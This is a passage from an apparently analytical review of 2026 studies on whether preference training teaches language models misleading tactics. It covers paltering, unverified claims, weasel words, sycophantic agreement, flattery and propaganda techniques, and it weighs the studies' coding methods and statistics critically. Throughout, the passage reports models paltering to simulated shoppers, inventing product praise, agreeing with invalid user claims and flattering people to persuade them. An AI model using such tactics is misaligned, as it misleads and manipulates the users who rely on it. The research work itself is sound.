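Training could raise all four counts just by making the answers longer. That could explain the small increases but not the large ones. Suppose that 20% of the shop answers contained an unverified claim before training and 75.6% did afterwards. If each sentence had the same independent chance of containing one, the answers would have to become more than six times as long. The paper prints four pairs of shop answers. The trained answer is longer in three of them, though never twice as long, and shorter in the fourth. The shorter answer contains the invented praise for the televisions' "deeper blacks", so training can introduce an unsupported claim without making the answer longer.

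Longer answers could explain much of the increases on BullshitEval. Answers only a third longer would be enough to raise a rate from 40% to 49.4%, and the paper doesn't report average lengths or rates per sentence.

Coder error could also produce a rise in measured paltering. If training changed only the style of the answers, o3-mini might flag the new style more readily. To explain the whole rise in the shop, either the share of real cases it caught or the share of answers without paltering that it wrongly flagged would have to increase by at least 58 percentage points, which is hard to believe. On the political questions, a shift of four points would be enough, and a shift of that size would be unremarkable. The coder disagreed with the human majority on 30% of the BullshitEval answers it was tested on for paltering, and the researchers did not validate it separately on answers from before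 and after training.

The counts of false "yes" answers are probably the most reliable of these results, because the coder had to judge only what the assistant claimed about one feature. Some answers are still ambiguous. The trained model's reply about HDR says that two televisions "might" meet the requirement, but also calls them "likely to have" it. A coder could record that as a positive claim or as uncertainty, and one who tended to record such replies as positive claims would find a larger increase in false "yes" answers.

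### What do the preferences reward?

If preference training spreads a tactic, the tactic should be more common in the answers that people or reward models prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* checked this in 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures cover only pairs in which one answer had the feature and the other didn't, so they don't show how many preferred answers contain lists or jargon.

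To find out what the reward models had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. For each feature, they compared the models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs.

| Exaggerated feature | How the reward models' choices compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | Disagreed on more than half of the pairs, favouring the vague answer too often |
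| Jargon | Disagreed on more than half of the pairs, favouring the jargon too often |
| Lists | Disagreed on about 15% of the pairs, since people liked lists too |
| Agreement with the user | Disagreed on about 41% of the pairs, but chose the agreeable answer no more often than people did |

Vagueness is the most relevant of these to misleading tactics. The researchers' example of a vague answer says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", which a coder might well call empty rhetoric. Training an assistant with reward models that favour such sentences more than people do would lead it to write them. This is an inference, because the researchers did not train an assistant with these reward models. Further training of the reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost reduced their disagreement with people by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon.

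Unlike reward models, language models used directly as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore reward flattery that people would not have favored.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates flattery from justified agreement. A language model graded how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Crowdworkers chose the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, ordinary users in Chatbot Arena, and annotators across five countries in Community Alignment. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair than the less agreeable one.

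| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. The results for valid factual claims support this. But the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users were much more likely to choose the answer that agreed with the claim. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the answer that didn't. Human preferences evidently don't reward flattery in general, but a developer's choice of dataset can determine whether they reward it when the claim is invalid.

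The same researchers also tested the effect of a reward directly by training copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with rewards from an LLM judge. The judge's instructions stressed either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. They didn't mention sycophancy, but some implied it. The instructions for social harmony, for example, favored avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

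After 1,000 training steps, models trained to stress a given value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of their answers, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500, so longer training might have widened it further. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Twenty values drawn at random produced gaps in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a reward can cause the behaviour, but the effect was only about three points even with the hand-picked values.

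### Comparing the checkpoints that developers release

Some developers release checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model. Comparing checkpoints is fairer than giving a finished assistant an extra round of training and comparing the results. The 2026 studies that use checkpoints measure agreement with the user and features of style, but none counts paltering, weasel words or unverified claims.

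*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models at every stage of training. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and another how often it sided with the user's stated opinion. A third scored whether advice protected the user's self-image, for instance by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the "final" column includes a training stage in which a program scored the outputs.

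| Behaviour | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
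| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was +0.3 points. Protecting the user's self-image increased almost entirely during SFT. OLMo 3's largest increase after SFT was in siding with the user's opinion, and it came in the program-scored stage, which didn't involve anyone's preferences.

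This narrows the usual claim considerably, at least for sycophancy, but human preferences could still be partly responsible. Developers often have existing assistants write the example answers for SFT, and those assistants have usually been through preference training, so a new model could pick up flattery from their answers before its own preference training begins. The scores for base models are also less certain than the others, because base models often produce incoherent answers or continue with invented questions, and Yang and colleagues had to discard such output.

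*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a much larger effect in the same OLMo model. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled between the SFT and DPO checkpoints and stayed high afterwards. Both results can be right. Yang and colleagues' scores for OLMo 3 after SFT were already between 60% and 84%, so they could not have doubled, and the other study must have used a test on which the model started much lower.

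The paper attributes the increase to how the training pairs were built, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to prefer flattery. Developers sometimes build pairs for DPO by taking the better answer from one model and the worse one from another. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the newly trained model became. Training only on such pairs produced more sycophancy than the released DPO checkpoint showed, while training only on pairs that GPT had judged produced less than half of the original effect. Preference training can therefore pass on a tactic from one model to another even when nobody selected the first model's answers for that tactic.

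Few studies have compared models across training stages, and their results for base models don't always agree. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, cites a study in which base models rarely gave up a correct answer after a simple challenge, while later versions did. In Yang and colleagues' data, the base models gave up correct answers more often than any SFT version of the same model. The wording of the challenge and the handling of incoherent replies probably explain much of the difference, so base models are a poor reference point until researchers agree on how to question them.

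The pattern across training stages is different again for style. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted uses of the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which chatbots often use to reject a view that no one has expressed. This rhetorical tactic is seldom misleading. Of 307 uses by commercial models, more than half were unnecessary, but only four were defective, for example because they rejected something true.

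In five families of open models, the construction became more frequent at every stage the researchers could compare. In the two families with DPO checkpoints, it increased more during DPO than during SFT. Tülu 3 gained 0.02 uses per 10,000 characters in SFT and 0.15 in DPO, and OLMo 2 gained 0.08 and 0.12. Several reward models also favoured the construction over a reordered version of the same sentence, even when the two versions scored equally for general quality.

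In the preference data for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the association between the construction and preferred answers disappeared once Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and for the proportion of Chinese text. Before the adjustment, preferred answers contained the construction 15% more often than rejected ones in Tülu 3's data and 27% more often in OLMo 2's, but they also differed in length. The checkpoint results also depend on how unfinished answers are handled. Some models kept writing until they reached the length limit, and leaving out those answers turned OLMo 2's increase during SFT into a decrease.

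## Which tactics are most common, and which mislead most?

The most common tactic varies between studies. In everyday conversations, models mostly give reasons, while on political questions the most common misleading tactic is vague or hedged wording. The strongest evidence of harm is for less common tactics. In a simulated shop, customers made worse choices after reading answers that contained half-truths or unsupported claims, while flowery language made no clear difference.

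The table compares five studies. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) had models write propaganda, while the other four examined conversations or answers to questions.

| Study | Sample | Unit | Scheme | Leading tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Simulated everyday conversations, five models | Turn, up to three labels | 40 persuasion techniques | Logical appeal (68.9%), framing (34.3%) |
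| Jones and colleagues | Models defending assigned answers to puzzles | Conversation | 14 features, ten of them about the adviser | Acknowledging the other view (57%), false statements (51%), mathematics (45%) |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro arguing about public policy | Response | Eight manipulative cues | Appeals to fear, othering, appeals to guilt |
| Liang and colleagues | Political opinion questions, five models | Answer | Four misleading tactics | Weasel words (36% to 83%, depending on the model) |
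| Jose and colleagues | Propaganda articles, three models | Count per article | Five propaganda techniques | Loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving, all above human levels |

### Everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues studied which techniques models use when nobody asks them to persuade. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit communities, which covered mental health, politics, marketing and simple explanations of complicated subjects. They turned each post into a one-sentence question, such as why more people now develop gluten intolerance when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years.

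Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) answered the 40 questions, and a simulated user replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or sharing an anecdote. Each combination of question, style and model ran once with a plain instruction to continue the conversation and once with an instruction to persuade, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

Under the plain instruction, the models used logical appeal in 68.9% of their turns. Framing, which presents facts in a particular light, was second at 34.3%, followed by reflective thinking (questions that prompt people to examine their own reasons), encouragement and evidence-based persuasion.

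Mental health was the exception, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% overall. It was also the most distinctive technique on that subject. Logical appeal appeared in 76% to 82% of turns on the other three subjects. If all four subjects contributed equally many turns, logical appeal must have appeared in about 40% of turns on mental health. A sample with more conversations about mental health would therefore produce a different ranking of techniques from the same models.

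The user's style mattered less than the subject, although compliments were 16 percentage points more common when the user shared an anecdote. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeal 9 points more often than average, GPT-5 used framing 8 points more often, and Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals 11 points more often.

Poungpeth and colleagues then coded 372 of the most upvoted human replies to the original posts. Only 63.4% of these replies contained any technique, 22.6% contained a logical appeal, and about 5% contained framing. People appealed to negative emotions about 10 percentage points more often than models did, and offered personal testimony about 8 points more often.

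Part of this gap is probably due to length, since a long answer has more room for techniques than a short comment. The coder, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, also agreed with experts more often on model answers. If the published score is defined in the usual way, at least one of the coder's labels matched an expert's for 98% of model answers and 73% of Reddit replies.

Even for model answers, the coder's precision was only 58.3%. This suggests that neither expert had chosen about four in ten of its labels, though turns with fewer than three techniques may also have lowered the score. The coder's published instructions give worked examples of seven techniques, including the five that were most frequent in the results. Those five may have been chosen as examples because they are common, but the examples may also have made the coder more likely to use those labels.

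When the researchers told the models to convince the user that their answer was correct, logical appeal rose to 77.4% of turns and framing to about 53%, while reflective thinking fell from about 21% to 3.7%. A model with that instruction has little reason to ask open questions. The limit of three labels per turn could exaggerate the fall, because a framing label leaves less room for others. Some of the extra logical appeals may come from the instruction's description of the model as an expert in simplifying complex information.

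### Propaganda on request

Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3 the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked for propaganda in one set of instructions and neutral news in another. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write propaganda.

The researchers counted techniques with six detectors, each trained on sentences from the 2019 propaganda corpus to detect one technique. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.76 for doubt to 0.92 for flag-waving. Three experts then marked techniques in 200 articles by Llama 3.1 without seeing the detectors' labels. For each technique, the table gives the weighted kappa for its count per article, then each model's use of it compared with human propaganda.

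| Technique | Kappa between experts | Kappa between detector and experts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 | More | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 | 4 times as much | No significant difference | Twice as much |
| Name-calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 | Similar | A third as much | About half as much |
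| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 | 3 times as much | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 | More | More | More |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The researchers dropped "doubt" because the detector agreed poorly with the experts. It mainly flagged questions, such as "Did they even really deploy the thing?", and often missed doubts expressed as statements.

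The remaining counts are more reliable for loaded language than for flag-waving or fear. The flag-waving detector reacted to phrases such as "our state", even in a message from someone praying for their state after an earthquake. The fear detector did not reliably distinguish alarmist writing from factual reports about danger.

The validation also provides little evidence about high counts, because it grouped all counts of four or more together. In a later test, Llama 3.1's propaganda averaged 24.1 instances per article, or almost five for each of the five remaining techniques. The experts also did not mark any articles by GPT-4o, which has the largest multiples in the table.

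The models favored emotional language partly because they were instructed to write in a "passionate and urgent tone", make bold claims and leave out opposing views. When instructed to write neutral news, all three models used less loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration than human writers of ordinary news. Models can therefore seem more or less inflammatory than people, depending on their instructions.

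Preference training spread misleading tactics in the simulated shop, but it can also reduce propaganda techniques when it rewards their absence. Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on pairs in which the neutral article was the preferred one, then asked it for propaganda again. DPO cut the average from 24.1 techniques per article to 5.3, and a related method that combines imitation with preference training cut it to 1.8.

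### Political questions and weasel words

Liang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about political opinions, statements about human rights and 17 American conspiracy theories. Weasel words were the most common of the four tactics for every model. On political opinions, they appeared in 36% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of its answers when the question raised a conspiracy theory in bad faith.

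The paper interprets this as strategic ambiguity, but the label probably also covers a lot of warranted caution, because the coder looks for words such as "some" and "might". The answer "Some people believe the moon landings were faked, but no good evidence supports this" contains "some" but is clear and correct. Similarly, "some economists argue" may accurately describe a disagreement over whether taxes should rise.

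A hedge is evasive only if the model could truthfully have given a firmer answer, but the coder isn't instructed to check this. The coder also agreed least with people on this category, and the researchers tested the coder on sales and advice scenarios, not political answers. The political figures are therefore better evidence of how often models use vague or hedged wording than of how often they evade a question. Coders could separate the two by first marking each hedge and then judging whether the evidence supports a firmer statement. This judgment would be easiest for conspiracy theories, where the facts are often settled.

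Giving the model a left- or right-leaning viewpoint made other tactics more common. For Llama 3.3 70B, empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36% of answers and paltering from 0% to 19%. Some of this increase may also come from the request itself, since a model that argues for one side will usually leave out facts that favour the other.

Asking models to reason before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) also changed how often they used each tactic on BullshitEval. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised empty rhetoric by 20.9 percentage points and paltering by 11.5. Most models used fewer weasel words when they reasoned first, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 points for Claude but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Longer answers or a coder that also read the reasoning could have raised the counts, but the paper doesn't report the length of the answers or specify whether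 the coder read the reasoning.

Asking a model to serve both a user and a company increased its use of all four tactics, whereas chain-of-thought prompting seems to replace some tactics with others. The increases in unverified claims for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were larger than any increase the paper reports for chain-of-thought prompting. Claude's use of weasel words also rose by 13.9 points.

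### Why the rankings can't be merged

A tactic can rank first only if the coding scheme has a category for it. Logical appeal is not among the four misleading tactics or the eight manipulative cues, so it could not have come first in either study. The list of 40 persuasion techniques likewise omits weasel words.

Some lists count honest reasoning as a persuasion tactic, so a study can find that models persuade in nearly every turn even if they rarely use misleading tactics.

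The units differ too. The 7,657 turns that Poungpeth and colleagues coded came from about 3,000 conversations, or roughly 2.6 turns each. If turns were independent, a technique that appeared in 68.9% of turns would appear in about 95% of conversations. This 95% is the figure to compare with the 57% of conversations in which models acknowledged the other view, though the topics and instructions would still differ. Researchers would have to code the same answers with several schemes to build a common ranking.

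### Worse choices in a simulated shop

A common tactic may do little harm, and a rare one may do a lot. Liang and colleagues estimated the harm in their simulated shop by measuring how good each customer's choice was (its utility) after the conversation. They then fitted this model, in which *E*, *W*, *P* and *U* are 1 if the answer contains empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering or unverified claims, and 0 otherwise:

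utility = β₀ + β_E E + β_W W + β_P P + β_U U + error

The table gives the coefficient and standard error for each tactic. Each coefficient estimates how much utility changes when an answer contains that tactic and the other three stay the same.

| Tactic | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
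| Paltering | −0.49 ± 0.06 | −0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 ± 0.06 | −0.53 ± 0.07 |

Paltering and unverified claims had similar coefficients before training. After training, paltering's coefficient was clearly the worst, while the one for unverified claims barely changed.

The average loss a tactic causes per answer is its frequency multiplied by its effect. Suppose paltering occurred in 20% of answers before training and 78% afterwards, consistent with the 58-point increase. If the coefficients measured real harm, the average loss per answer would grow from 0.10 (0.20 × 0.49) to 0.69 (0.78 × 0.89). Most of this sevenfold growth would come from paltering becoming more common, and the rest from it becoming more harmful.

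Confounding is a bigger problem than reverse causation, which is unlikely because the customer chose after reading the answer. Even an honest assistant could not have pointed the customer who wanted an OLED screen to a television that was certain to have one. An assistant also has more incentive to mislead when the desired feature is missing. Poor options could therefore cause both the paltering and some of the low utility, and the statistical model has no term for the options available.

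This could also explain part of the change after training. The trained model answered "yes" to nearly everyone, so its answers were usually honest when the product had the feature and misleading when it didn't. Paltering flags may therefore have correlated more strongly with poor options after training, which would make the coefficient more negative even if each half-truth did no more harm than before.

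The near-zero coefficient for weasel words needs similarly careful interpretation. Hedged answers may look harmless partly because the alternatives had become worse. The trained model often claimed outright that a product had a feature it lacked, while a customer who reads "might have it" has at least some warning. The coder was also least reliable on weasel words, and random labelling errors pull a coefficient towards zero.

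On the available evidence, paltering and unverified claims are the most likely of the four tactics to cause harm. This result comes from one shop, though, and possibly from simulated customers. Comparing several answers to the same customer about the same products, with and without the half-truth, would be more convincing.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether more manipulation meant more persuasion. In their public policy experiments, telling Gemini to use manipulative cues more than tripled the share of responses containing them. Both groups that talked to Gemini changed their views more than people who read cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

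Random assignment rules out the possibility that the model manipulated only the people who were hard to convince, so this comparison is fairly strong evidence that extra cues did not help much. But the instructions changed more than the number of cues. In the group without the request for manipulation, the model was told not to deceive, and it may have made better arguments in the space that cues took up in the other group.

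The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If about 600 people in each group started on the opposite side, and about 30% of them switched, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups would be roughly five percentage points.

The researchers also found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position in dialogues containing appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so in dialogues containing othering (setting one group against another) or attempts to undermine trust in sources such as the news media.

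These correlations can't show which cues work, because each label covers a whole dialogue. A model may have turned to fear or guilt after someone resisted, or used more othering (attacks on outsiders) once someone had begun to agree.

Differences between countries and policies could also create a correlation between othering and persuasion. People in India, Britain and the United States changed their minds at different rates, and some policies give a model more opportunity to blame a group. If the model used othering most where people were already easiest to persuade, othering would look effective even if it had no effect. The researchers tested several cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the associations could also be due to chance.

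### Flattery and misleading statements

In the puzzle conversations of Jones and colleagues, four of the adviser's tactics were significantly associated with persuasion when tested individually. The table gives odds ratios for conversations in which the person at first disagreed with the model. Values above 1 mean that persuasion was more common when the tactic was present.

| Tactic | Tested by itself | Adjusted for other tactics | Opening message only |
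|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.49 |
| Misleading statements | 1.51 | 1.58 | Not significant |
| Appeals to authority | 0.56 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Acknowledging the other view | 0.39 | Not significant | Not significant |

If a model persuades 70% of people without flattery, an odds ratio of 1.55 means it would persuade about 78% with flattery, and 2.49 means about 85%.

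The evidence is stronger for flattery, because its association also holds for the model's opening message. The analysis of that message adjusts for the length of the person's opening message and for whether it was a question, expressed disagreement or probed the model's claims.

The person's tone could still matter. Someone who begins tentatively may be both more likely to receive a compliment and easier to persuade, and none of those adjustments fully accounts for tentativeness.

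The association for misleading statements is harder to interpret. The human coders agreed least on this label, and it includes urging the person to pick a wrong answer, which a model may do once the person begins to waver.

The same association could arise because models sometimes concede. They did so in 11% of conversations in which they were defending a wrong answer against someone who disagreed. Across all disagreements, models persuaded 8% of people when they conceded and 71% when they didn't. A model that concedes early has fewer chances to mislead, so conversations without misleading statements probably include more of these failures to persuade. In the extreme case where models that conceded never made misleading statements, concessions alone would produce a larger association than the one in the table.

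Even if flattery caused people to agree with the model, it would not be misleading in itself. The analyses combine conversations in which the model defended correct answers with those in which it defended wrong ones, so some of the people it persuaded ended up better informed. Models also do not seem to need flattery to persuade people. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it on their first question.
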